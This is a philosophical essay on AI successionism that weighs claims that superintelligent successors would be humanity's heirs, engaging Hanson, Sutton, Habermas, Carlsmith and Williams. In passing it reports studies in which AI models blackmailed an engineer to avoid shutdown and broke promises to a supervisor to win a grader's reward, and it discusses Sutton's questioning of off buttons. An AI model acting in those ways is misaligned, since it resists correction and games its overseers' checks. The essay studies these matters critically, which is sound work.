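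Another answer is that upbringing shapes people without dictating to them. Patel suggested to Sutton that parents should give their children good values in case they end up with power, rather than plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel. Sutton responded by asking whether there are any universal values that we can all agree on. Even if there are none, the comparison weakens premise 3, because a woman whose parents raised her to be honest isn't their instrument when she tells the truth. But it doesn't weaken premise 2, because if she becomes a judge, her parents haven't written her judgments. They can still take pride in her and in having raised her well. Humans could feel the same about their successors, whose character they would have influenced but whose deeds they would not have authored.

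Humans keep more of a claim to the future if they share authorship of it with their successors. When Antoni Gaudí died in 1926, most of the Sagrada Família in Barcelona was unbuilt, and architects were still working on it a century later. People still rightly call it Gaudí's church, because his successors have tried to build what he had in mind, though they were free to do otherwise. So free agents can carry out someone else's work, and a superintelligence that freely chose to pursue human purposes might keep the future substantially ours.

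This is the best way out of the dilemma, but it has two conditions. First, the founders must leave a plan definite enough to follow, and choosing a ruler doesn't count as one. Gaudí's successors get the credit where they made their own choices, as the sculptor Josep Maria Subirachs did with the angular figures on the church's Passion façade. Second, the successors must stay faithful to the plan, and humans in Future A could do nothing if they abandoned it. Even if both conditions were met, shared authorship wouldn't restore what the humanist wants, since Gaudí can no longer change his mind about the church.

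### How it looks to the successor

Human authorship may also be a problem for the successors themselves. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) considers parents who choose some of their child's genes to give her particular talents. He argues that when she finds out, she may no longer be able to see herself as the "undivided author" of her own life, because the designer has made himself its "co-author". He objects less to genetic changes that prevent serious diseases, because one can assume the child would agree to them.

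Habermas thinks the harm is to how a genetically modified person understands herself. He doesn't say that genes fix what she will do, or that other people will treat her badly. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, defends him on this point, arguing that critics who accuse him of genetic determinism misread him by concentrating on empirical conditions.

Ordinary parents try to shape their children too, but Habermas thinks a child can answer them. If her parents push her to play the piano, she can dispute their reasons at the time or reject them when she grows up, but she can't argue with a genetic programme. She also outgrows her ordinary dependence on her parents, but she can never change places with someone who designed her; the product, Habermas writes, cannot "draw up a design for its designer".

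His critics doubt that the difference is so great. Herissone-Kelly sets out two of their objections in *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*. John Harris points out that parents and teachers greatly shape everyone's life, so if such influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have had it. Michael Sandel adds that people don't choose their own genes anyway, so a designer doesn't take that choice away from them. Habermas replies that some early training, such as drilling a small child to become a tennis champion, may be as irreversible as a genetic change, and that parents who impose it are open to the same criticism. His reply is consistent, but it makes much ordinary parenting suspect.

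Herissone-Kelly tries to rescue the idea with a different argument. He suggests that an action is fully ours only if it comes from abilities that no human being, ourselves included, has wholly chosen. He feels that if he had his genes altered so that he could run a four-minute mile, it would make little difference whether he or somebody else ran it. He offers this as an intuition, and not everyone will share it, since someone who reads *Middlemarch* after laser eye surgery has certainly read it herself.

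Successionists face a problem whichever side is right. If Habermas is right, a superintelligence whose values we had designed would have reason to resent our claim to be co-authors of its life, and successionists would be harming the heirs they celebrate. If Harris and Sandel are right, a designed person is as much the author of her life as anyone else, so her designers can't claim her deeds as theirs just because they designed her.

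Unlike Habermas's child, a superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own values, and it could certainly design changes to the people who designed it. If it replaced the values we had given it, we would no longer be its co-authors. If we made such replacement impossible, we would keep some authorship, but the superintelligence would be permanently in the position that Habermas thinks no person should be in.

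### A toy model of fading credit

Successors would build their own successors, so human authorship would have to survive many generations of machines. A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate how fast it might fade.

Suppose humans design the first superintelligence entirely by themselves, which is generous, given how much of the work AI already does. After that, humans do a fraction *h* of the work of designing each new generation, and the previous generation of machines does the rest. Let *t* be the fraction of credit that passes from a mind to its makers. If *s*(*n*) is the human share of the credit for designing generation *n*, then

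*s*(*n* + 1) = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *t* × *s*(*n*), with *s*(0) = 1.

The first term is what humans contribute directly. The second is the machines' contribution, multiplied by the fraction of the credit that passes back to their makers and then by the human share of that credit. With *h* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.5, the human share in the next generation is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.55. Over many generations, it settles at *h* / (1 − (1 − *h*)*t*), which is about 0.18.

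| Human part of each design (*h*) | Credit passed back (*t*) | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are shares of the credit for designing the machines, but the authorship claim is about what the machines do. By the same reasoning, their makers would get only a fraction *t* of the credit for that. In the top row of the table, humans would get about 9 per cent of the credit for what their successors do.

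A large *h* would also keep the human share high, but humans could keep doing much of the design only if they kept control of it, and that would be continuing authorship. Once the machines design their successors alone, *h* is zero, and any *t* below 1 eventually reduces the human share to nothing. The claim that the future would remain fully ours therefore requires *t* to be exactly 1.

It is hard to see why humans should get all the credit for what their successors do. If all the credit for a mind's work passed to its makers, the credit for the first superintelligence would pass from the engineers to their parents and teachers, and so on back through the generations. Humanity today would then have no claim to it, just as Dante would have none to the *Divine Comedy*. To avoid this, a successionist has to say that humans keep the credit for their own work while machines pass all of theirs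 back to their makers. That distinction would make sense if the machines were tools, but successionists want them to be humanity's heirs.

Unlike credit in the model, real values may not fade smoothly. Moravec expected the basic principles of his machines to last for ages and change by natural selection. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, describes mathematically how a trait such as honesty might pass through a series of modified AI systems. At each stage, the trait may have one descendant, several, or none, and in his framework a trait that disappears at one stage never returns. So a human value that had survived many careful redesigns might still be lost in a single careless one.

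### Do the intended values take hold?

Makers can have the kind of founding authorship Gaudí has only if they first get their purposes into the system. Anthropic has written a "constitution" for Claude, a statement of how it should behave and why, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making Claude live up to it. Earlier Claude models had sometimes done terrible things in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

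The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but this only reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning about why to resist, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on examples of an AI advising people who faced dilemmas worked as well as training on a set of temptation examples 28 times the size. It also led to better results on a broader test of behaviour, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass one kind of test.

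This supports the idea of founding authorship. It also bears on Habermas's distinction between upbringing and programming, because teaching a system the reasons for a value looks more like upbringing than like choosing its genes. But the method remains closer to programming in one respect, because a model in training has no chance to refuse the lesson, whereas a child can dispute her parents' reasons and sometimes change their minds.

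Claude also did much of the teaching, by drafting the dilemmas and rewriting the model answers to fit the constitution. The rewriting was the most important step, since without it the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. People still did more to decide what to teach, because they wrote the constitution and designed the procedure. But *h*, the human share of the work, is already below 1 even for values.

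It is less clear how deep the values go. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model may give one answer when asked what Claude believes and another when asked what it believes itself, as an actor can tell you what Macbeth wants without wanting it. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that did very well on their tests. According to Lindsey, efforts to shape Claude's character often generalise poorly, changing how it behaves in some contexts and not in others. This matters for the authorship claim because governing a world would be unlike anything in the training, and values that hold only in familiar situations might not hold there.

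Training can also instil a motive that nobody intended. AI companies train models on tasks that an automated grader scores, and a model may learn to aim for a high score instead of what its developers wanted the score to measure. The two motives are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate a model's pursuit of what it believes its grader rewards from its pursuit of what it believes its developer's leaders prefer. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped.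 Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

A version from late in the training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. So the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well, and much less on its makers' supposed wishes.

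These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the result doesn't show that the models people use today are like this. The trend was also stronger on some tests than on others. But Kutasov and colleagues say their methods are not enough to stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed grader, and that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved.

If a superintelligence that wanted high marks came to power, humans would have caused everything it did without having given it its aims. The Sagrada Família is still Gaudí's because the architects who came after him wanted to build it. The superintelligence, by contrast, would follow our plan only while it thought someone was grading it.

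## Are AI systems our descendants?

A successionist who gives up the authorship claim can still argue that AI systems are our descendants, so their future is our lineage's future. This descent claim does not require AI systems to follow our plans, just as a daughter who ignores every plan her parents made for her is still their daughter. Moravec and Minsky called the machines our children because they would inherit our minds and culture. Hanson goes further and argues that AI systems are literally our descendants in evolutionary terms.

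### Hanson's argument

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and later became an economist. He set out his case in August 2023 in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, when many well-known people were warning that AI might cause human extinction. He suspects that recent progress has set off an old instinct. Evolution taught our ancestors to fear strange and powerful rivals, and people now picture AI as something like an alien invasion. Hanson thinks the instinct is misfiring, because these strangers are family. His argument runs like this:

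1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour.
2. DNA used to hold most of the "genes" in this sense, as it had since early in the history of life, but in humans culture has held most of them for ten thousand years or more.
3. We want AI systems to share our world, so we are giving them human tendencies, such as valuing laughter, friendship, music, law and democracy. When they help build better AI systems, they will tend to pass these on.
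4. So AI systems will carry our genes, and they are "literally our descendants".
5. Natural selection favours instincts that favour descendants, including very different ones, so fighting AI systems because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson compares AI with emigration from Earth. He thinks it would be a mistake to ban space travel on the grounds that space is much bigger than Earth, so space people would one day dominate Earth people and might even kill them. Once both groups exist, it may make sense to side with your own, but there are no space people yet, and the first ones will be descendants of people who live on Earth now. He thinks of AI systems as descendants who will spread out into the space of possible minds.

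Hanson makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's, for whom some hostility might make sense. That may be a small group, since almost anyone's great-grandchildren could emigrate. But nobody's great-grandchildren can grow up to be AI systems, unless they move their minds into machines. So in the case of AI, Hanson's exception covers everyone who has children or hopes to. He could reply that AI systems will be everyone's descendants because they carry everyone's culture, but then he would be assuming that AI systems are our descendants, and the analogy couldn't support that claim.

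### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. According to Hamilton's rule, it does so when

*r* × *B* > *C*

where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Biologists count the costs and benefits in offspring. The table shows what happens when the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3.

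| Who gets the help | Relatedness (*r*) | *r* × *B* | More than the cost? | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes | More than 2 |
| Niece or nephew | 0.25 | 0.75 | No | More than 4 |
| First cousin | 0.125 | 0.375 | No | More than 8 |
| AI system | 0 | 0 | No | No benefit is enough |

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. On average, a brother shares half of his genes and a first cousin an eighth, so either group would together carry as many copies of his genes as he does. This reasoning doesn't extend to any number of AI systems, because they have no DNA.

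Hanson would not be surprised by this, since he thinks most of our "genes" are now in culture. But he then needs a cultural version of *r*, and researchers have not agreed on a suitable one. Theorists can define cultural relatedness for a single trait in a mathematical model, and anthropologists have used World Values Survey answers to estimate how far apart whole countries are culturally. Neither method gives a general figure for how closely a person is related to a machine.

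It would be hard to produce a single figure for cultural relatedness. A child gets half of each parent's DNA, so 0.5 is a good figure for nearly every gene. But a son may take on all of his mother's language, half of her politics and none of her religion, and get the rest of his culture from friends and television. His cultural relatedness to her differs by trait, and any overall figure depends on how much weight language gets compared with religion. Hanson would also need to say what counts as cultural offspring. If a novelist's readers count, a childless bestselling author may be fitter than a mother of ten, but nobody knows how many readers should count as much as one child.

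A further difficulty is that relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely a relative is than a random member of the population to carry the same version of a gene. A stranger scores about 0 and an identical twin scores 1. This is different from the fraction of DNA that two individuals share. Any two people share more than 99 per cent of their DNA, so if *r* meant that fraction, natural selection would favour helping strangers almost as much as helping one's own children.

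A language model trained on the writing of millions of people may share a great deal with you, including your language and many of your jokes, but your neighbours share these things with you too. Measured against other people, the model's cultural relatedness to you is therefore about zero, and it may be below zero if you speak Quechua and the model learned mostly from English. Measured against all possible minds, its relatedness to you is high, but so is every living person's. Either way, you have no evolutionary reason to prefer the model to the people it might displace.

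Hanson can say that he isn't asking anyone to prefer AI, only to stop treating it as an enemy. That is reasonable if humans and AI systems would both flourish, but it doesn't justify accepting Futures B and C, where no humans are left. Those futures might be a success by the standard of culture, but by the standard of DNA they would be a complete failure for every human family. Hanson can call resistance to them an evolutionary mistake only if he has already decided to count culture and ignore DNA.

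Part of the descent claim is still true, because AI systems descend from human culture much as French descends from Latin. But nobody concludes that Latin speakers had a duty to make way for French speakers.

### What natural selection favours

Even if the biological argument were correct, it would not settle what anyone should do. Hanson writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring your own generation over later ones, but this can only mean that such a tendency is unlikely to spread. A man who donated to every sperm bank in the country might do very well by Hamilton's rule, but men who don't donate are doing nothing wrong, and neither are couples who use contraception or adopt a stranger's baby.

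Perhaps Hanson means only to explain the fear of AI, not to tell people how to live. If the fear comes from an instinct that misfires, the feeling by itself is poor evidence of danger, but there may be other evidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), points out that some differences justify fear. If Bob, unlike you, likes murder and is about to become powerful, you have good reason to worry about your children. People have often mistaken harmless strangers for people like Bob, so Carlsmith thinks we should be very wary of such fears, but he doesn't think they always amount to hatred.

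### Why parents favour their own children

If Hanson is right that AI systems are our descendants, whether we should favour them for that reason depends on why parents may favour their children. It could be because their children resemble them, because they brought the children into existence, or because of the life they share.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny explains our special concern for particular people mainly by our shared history with them. *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History*, by Nina Brewer-Davis, describes his example of two travellers. One gets help from many people along the road. He owes each of them thanks, but once he has repaid a favour he can move on. The other gets the same help from a single companion, and comes to have a lasting reason to care what happens to that companion. Kolodny thinks a history with one person is more than the sum of its separate encounters.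 In the case of parents, he adds that society as a whole is responsible for children, and that parents have a share of this responsibility.

Brewer-Davis thinks Kolodny doesn't explain why shared history matters. She thinks it matters because people who spend time together change each other's beliefs, desires and values, and so help make each other who they are. Parents do this to their children more than anyone else does, and children change their parents too. She finds biology a much less convincing explanation, because it can't account for adoption.

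| | Same DNA? | Did the older party create them? | Do they share a life? | What the older party usually owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted child | No | No | Yes | Everything a parent owes |
| Sperm donor's unknown child | Half | In part | No | Little or nothing |
| Pupil | No | No | In school hours | Good teaching and fair treatment |
| Future superintelligence | No | Only its makers did | Not yet | In dispute |

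The cases of the adopted child and the donor's child suggest that a shared life matters much more than DNA. The pupil is a problem for Hanson in particular, because a teacher passes on a great deal of culture and so, by his definition, her pupils carry her "genes". After thirty years she may have a thousand such pupils, but hardly anyone would blame her for rescuing her own son from a fire before one of them.

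Shared history may not be the whole explanation. *Parental Partiality and Future Children* (Douglas, 2019) considers a parent whose child is so estranged that they have no prospect of a loving relationship. If the child fell into desperate need, the parent would surely still have a special reason to help. This might be because the parent created the child, or agreed to look after him. Similarly, a company that created an AI capable of suffering could have a special duty to look after it. But that duty would belong to the company, and wouldn't make the rest of us the AI's parents.

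Douglas is mainly interested in children who don't exist yet. He imagines a couple who win £10,000 and save it to educate a child they haven't conceived, instead of giving it to a charity that educates poor children. He argues that their reasons are usually weaker than the reasons parents have to favour a living child, partly because the couple aren't attached to any particular child. For example, if a friend's phone call makes a man fifteen minutes late in giving a sperm sample at a fertility clinic, and a different sperm fertilises the egg, he and his partner will have a different child, but they won't feel that they have lost anyone.

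Nobody has a shared history with a future superintelligence. If a laboratory changed its training data slightly and got a different mind, no one would mourn the one it would otherwise have built. Hanson denies that future AI systems are our rivals, emphasising that they don't exist yet. But the fact that they don't exist yet also weakens any parental reason to favour them, especially over living people, who have histories with one another.

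People may have stronger ties to the AI systems they already use. A woman who talked to the same system every day for ten years, while it remembered her and changed in response, might have the sort of relationship that Kolodny and Brewer-Davis describe. But her loyalty would be to that system, not to AI systems in general. Kolodny also thinks that people who have been involved with the same institution or culture, such as former students of one school, owe each other some solidarity. AI systems that had really taken part in human culture might be owed this solidarity too. That would make them more like fellow alumni than offspring, so it wouldn't give them a claim to inherit the world.

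Sutton avoids some of these difficulties because he doesn't regard descent as a biological fact. He told Patel that we can choose whether to treat AI systems as our offspring. Adoption creates families by choice, so some people could perhaps adopt AI systems. But people can adopt only for themselves, and their choice doesn't oblige anyone else to treat AI systems as heirs.

### The off button

Sutton has also used the comparison with children to question whether we should want to control AI. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether you would want a button that could turn your child off if she did the wrong thing. He complains that much of the discussion about AI assumes we want this kind of control.

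Most parents would be horrified by a button that turned off their child, but some of their reasons don't apply to AI. Turning off a child would kill her, whereas engineers can stop an AI system, keep a copy and start it again later, so the button might be closer to a general anaesthetic. Parents also have other ways to deal with bad behaviour. They can carry a small child out of the room, and once she is grown, courts, police and billions of other adults roughly as strong as she is can restrain her. A superintelligence might be too powerful for any of them to restrain.

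The comparison also looks different if the child will hold power. A mother whose son became president wouldn't want a button that killed him, but she could love him and still want Congress to be able to remove him. If an AI system governed people, an off button would serve much the same purpose as impeachment.

Sutton's question is harder to answer if the system's own interests count as much as a person's. On Pettit's account of freedom, which Sparrow used against Future A, people who could stop such a mind whenever they liked would dominate it, even if they never did so. Strict rules about who could stop it, and why, would make their power less arbitrary. But the difficulty is also a reason not to create a mind we would have to keep under such a threat.

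### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with children is partly sound. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, as infants depend on their parents for food. Training shapes the systems' values before they can have any say in them. Companies also give their systems longer tasks and less supervision as the systems become more reliable, much as parents gradually give their children more independence.

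Children don't normally displace other people's children. Each new generation comes from hundreds of millions of families, so it can take over from the old one without excluding any family. A handful of companies would make the AI successors, and everyone's grandchildren would have to live under these systems or give way to them.

Parents also don't sell their children's labour. AI companies charge for their systems' work, run thousands of copies at once and retrain a system if customers dislike how it behaves. Parents who treated a child this way would lose custody. If AI systems are our children, successionists should demand that the companies stop. Hanson objects to controlling AI too tightly and describes full alignment as a kind of enslavement, but he also relies on the market to make AI systems resemble us. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a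 conversation in which Hanson predicts that AI systems will acquire many of our values because acting as if they had them will make them better products.

According to Slashdot, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier has heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes people too committed to the human species. Lanier thinks few people believe this, though some of them are influential. Those who do can't easily ask the public to feel like parents towards AI, because they distrust the judgement of actual parents.

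### Do future generations frighten us too?

Hanson has a better argument, which doesn't depend on biology. Even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, human values will go on changing. Our distant human descendants may care about things that mean nothing to us and neglect things that we love. We accept this risk in having descendants, as our ancestors did with us. So people who fear AI because its values might drift away from ours are partly afraid of future generations.

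Lantz paraphrases Hanson's discussions of this with the AI researcher Katja Grace and with Mowshowitz. Grace suggested that some core values, such as enjoying happiness, have changed little, and that biology may limit what humans can value, whereas AI could have any values at all. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropologists have found enormous variety in what humans value. Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of our world and find a lot of good in it. In reply, Hanson listed things that would upset them, including our neglect of their gods, our disrespect for elders and our preference for romance over duty to family.

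Hanson also asked what we want to preserve. You might not mind if people forgot a song, as long as they still listened to hip hop. You might accept the end of hip hop if there was still music, or even the end of music if people had something equally complex and expressive. Hanson can't find a principle that tells us where to stop. But people can recognise some losses without one. Someone who is unsure whether she would miss hip hop may still be quite sure that she would regret a world in which nobody enjoyed anything.

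Fear of future generations can also be reasonable, because being related to people doesn't oblige us to trust them. Patel reminded Sutton that the Nazis were human. If we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them.

AI could also make us live with the results sooner. Hanson told Mowshowitz that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. If values change in step with growth, the change that comes with ten doublings takes 150 years. He also thinks the economy could double every year and its main participants would still adapt, in which case ten doublings would take ten years. People alive now might then have to live by values as foreign to them as the values of 2000 would have been to someone born in 1850. The blog post *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* argues that solving AI alignment would not remove the worry about value drift, because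 AI would still make the future arrive much faster.

Carlsmith gives the fullest reply to Hanson. As he reconstructs Hanson's charge, people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to kill everyone and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson believes both expectations are false, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice in favour of one's own group.

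Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to reject fears of losing control to AI systems. Companies will train AI systems to fit into the human economy, but that doesn't guarantee that the systems will have human values. Hanson also expects laws and social pressure to restrain AI systems as they restrain people, but these restraints might fail if AI systems had most of the hard power. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that AI systems might never unite against us, just as clever people don't band together against everyone else. That is a good reason not to assume that all AI systems would act together, but humans could still lose control if they were caught in a conflict between AI systems.

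Carlsmith then supposes that Hanson is right about human values drifting, and that our distant descendants would create a world we found worthless. He argues that if you want the future to be good, this is a reason to seek more influence over how values change, not to stop worrying about AI.

Hanson could ask whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong question, because almost everyone is glad to have the values they have. If we created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith would instead ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after thinking it over. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If we could explain to him why he was wrong, he might agree and see that preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

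It is therefore reasonable to care how values change, not only whether they do. Suppose one woman loses her religious faith after years of reading and argument, and another loses hers after a blow to the head. Their beliefs may have changed by the same amount, but the first woman has much better reason to trust her new ones.

Hanson doubts that arguments have done much to change people's values. He told Grace that people acquired farmers' values when they began to farm, and have partly returned to foragers' values as they have grown richer. He may well be right about the causes. The contraceptive pill probably did more to change sexual morality than any philosopher did. But people can approve of a change on reflection even if reflection didn't cause it, and many women who have thought hard about life before the pill don't want to return to it.

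Some changes would fail this test. A devout Athenian might learn everything about our world and still be appalled that nobody sacrifices to Athena. Hanson is right that such people lost something they cared about, and that we seldom think about their loss. But Carlsmith replies that if the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, then leaving the future as uncontrolled as they did would probably lead to a future that horrifies us.

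Hanson made the point again in 2025, when he objected that the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book would apply to any descendants who had changed, not just to AI. Grace's suggestion about biology is a partial answer. Our great-grandchildren may hold very different opinions from ours, but they will almost certainly have brains like ours, and they will grow up among older people who can argue with them. AI systems need not have anything like a human brain, and they could go through many generations in the time it takes a child to finish school.

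Carlsmith doesn't think caring about the future entitles us to fix its values now. He wants to leave room for moral progress, and he is uneasy about one generation controlling the next. In his next essay, he finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but says it points at "a real discomfort". He distinguishes influencing which minds come to exist from tampering with a mind that already exists. If a boulder is about to hit a button that will create Sally, and you divert it so that it creates Bill instead, you haven't brainwashed Sally. But he admits that training today's AI systems is more like altering an existing mind than choosing between Sally and Bill, which makes the worry about brainwashing more serious.

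Hanson fears that too much control would be worse. He thinks that if people tried to prevent every large change in values, humanity might never leave the solar system and would slowly decay. He would rather have descendants who spread across the galaxies, even if they seemed very strange to us. When Grace asked whether we could delay to gain more influence over future values, he doubted that it would make any difference in the long run. But a delay would matter to the people alive during it, because they would have time to learn what sort of minds they were about to create and could still decide not to create them.

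## Is loyalty to humans a form of speciesism?

If AI systems are not our descendants, we don't owe them what parents owe their children, and a humanist may feel free to put humans first. Successionists can reply that she still has no good reason to favour humans, and that her preference is speciesism, the charge Page reportedly made against Musk.

People first made the charge of speciesism on behalf of animals. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, in a leaflet against animal experiments, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer's definition, which *Science and Speciesism* quotes, is "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against others. The word is meant to sound like "racism" and "sexism".

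### Equal consideration

Singer's argument rests on the principle of equal consideration of interests, under which similar interests get equal weight, whoever has them. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet gives the example of Hugh, a human who enjoys Chopin, and Pete, a pig who enjoys wallowing in mud. Even if Hugh and Pete benefit equally from these activities, a speciesist would give more weight to Hugh's interest because he is human.

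Equal consideration doesn't require equal treatment. Singer points out in *All Animals are Equal* that a pig can't vote, so it is meaningless to talk of its right to vote. Similarly, an AI system might have no use for a pension but a strong interest in keeping its memories.

Applied to AI, the charge against the humanist runs like this:

1. How much an interest counts does not depend on the species of the being that has it, or on what that being is made of.
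2. Some AI systems could have interests.
3. So their interests would count as much as the like interests of humans.
4. Someone who prefers humans as such gives those systems' interests less weight.
5. So preferring humans as such is a prejudice, like racism.

Premise 2 depends on what an interest is. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks even a plant has an interest in getting water. In *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2016) doubts this, because a car would then seem to have an interest in getting oil. If DeGrazia is right, an AI system that feels nothing has no interests to discount, and people can damage it but can't harm it. Nobody knows whether any AI system feels anything, but premise 2 requires only that some could.

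### What the charge would prove

If the charge of speciesism is sound, it applies most clearly to a company that sells the labour of conscious AI systems without ever asking what this is like for them. Such a company would be treating their interests as if they hardly counted. The charge would also apply to Moravec's plan to keep superior machines in bondage, unless the machines really enjoyed serving.

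The charge of speciesism doesn't apply so easily to someone who would rather nobody built a superintelligence. A couple who decide against a third child aren't giving that child's interests less weight than their own, because there is no such child. One can accept equal consideration of interests without also accepting, as some philosophers do, that we have a reason to create happy beings simply because the world would then contain more happiness.

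The principle also does not by itself support a future without humans. People have interests in staying alive, keeping their homes and having a say in how they live, and these count as much as the similar interests of any machine. In Future C, AI systems kill everyone, ignoring all of these interests. An AI that killed people because they were not AIs would itself be speciesist. In Future B, people freely stop having children. This need not involve ignoring anyone's interests, but the principle gives people no reason to stop.

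This protection has a limit, because interests of equal weight can add up. If enough machines stood to gain from our land and electricity, their combined interests might outweigh ours. For an opponent of superintelligence, that is another reason not to create billions of machines that want the same things we do.

### A problem with the principle

Kagan attacked the principle itself in "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" (2016). Jaquet presents his attack as a dilemma about the phrase "like interests".

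"Like interests" could mean interests that make an equal difference to the well-being of those who have them. The principle then seems false, because many people think an innocent prisoner's suffering matters more than the equal suffering of a prisoner justly punished for a horrible crime. Alternatively, the phrase could mean interests that are alike in every morally relevant way. The principle is then hard to deny, but a speciesist can accept it and add that species is morally relevant.

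Singer replied that his principle can justify punishing the guilty, since punishment deters crime. Jaquet objects that this doesn't explain why the guilty prisoner's suffering should matter less. Jaquet still rejects speciesism, because merely biological properties, such as skin colour or body shape, never affect how much someone's interests count. A successionist could extend this argument to silicon. If a silicon mind can think and feel as we do, what it is made of seems irrelevant to how much its interests count.

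Parents are another counterexample to equal consideration, and a more useful one for the humanist. A mother who feeds her own son first doesn't think his hunger is worse than another boy's. She has a special reason to care about it, and she expects other mothers to have the same reason to care about their sons. Jaquet describes a parallel view about species, "indexical speciesism", on which humans have no higher standing than other beings but owe one another special consideration. This is the same view as species-loyal humanism. Someone who holds it can agree that a machine's pain is as bad as a human's, but has to explain why sharing a species justifies special consideration, as sharing a family does, when sharing a skin colour does not.

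### Williams and the aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of loyalty to humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006. He begins with the old belief that human beings matter to the universe. Renaissance writers who celebrated humanity believed this, as did Luther, who thought humans wretched but still of central concern to God. Many people now think that humans hardly matter because they are a speck in a vast cosmos. Williams thinks these people are making a similar mistake, because they assume that humans have failed a cosmic test of importance when no such test exists.

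People who put humans first therefore need only think that humans are "more important to us", which Williams finds hardly surprising. They needn't believe that humans are more important in absolute terms. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

If Williams is right that the universe has no point of view, that also weakens one argument for succession. Page reportedly called digital life the next step in cosmic evolution, but such a universe has no preference about what comes next.

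Williams then compares loyalty to humans with racism. He says that few racists have offered race alone as a reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they mistreated. But "she's a human being" works as a reason without further support. We could mention that humans have language and technology, but that isn't why we would pull her out of the fire. Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove loyalty to humans innocent, since a critic could say it only shows how deep the prejudice goes.

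Williams also points out that animals can't argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. But this difference doesn't help defend loyalty to humans over AI, because a chatbot can already ask why its interests should count for less and dispute the answer, even if we doubt that it is conscious. A superintelligence could do this better than any of us. Williams recognised that beings who could answer back would raise a new kind of question, and he ended the essay by imagining such beings.

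Aliens who want to destroy us are an easy case, because we would defend ourselves. Others might be kind but so disgusting that we couldn't bear to live with them. The most interesting aliens are pleasant to look at, benevolent and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Life under them would be much like Future A, in which humans live well but no longer make the decisions.

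Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would call on everyone to defend humanity, and everyone would understand the appeal. He concludes that loyalty to one's species is a moral idea we already have. We seldom need to put it into words, because no other species we know of can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

Finally, Williams supposes that these wise and fair-minded aliens decide that we will never improve and that this part of the universe would be better without us. People who reject loyalty to humans as a prejudice might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their reluctance wasn't another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

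The story shows that loyalty to our species makes sense and that many people would feel it, but not that they would be right. Williams grants that group loyalties have often come with lies and violence. The resisters could also argue that nobody may take over another people's affairs uninvited, or kill the innocent to improve the universe. The aliens could say the same if we landed on their planet, so these arguments don't favour our own kind. Williams's challenge is hardest for utilitarians to answer, because they judge actions by how much good they do overall and can't treat such rules as absolute.

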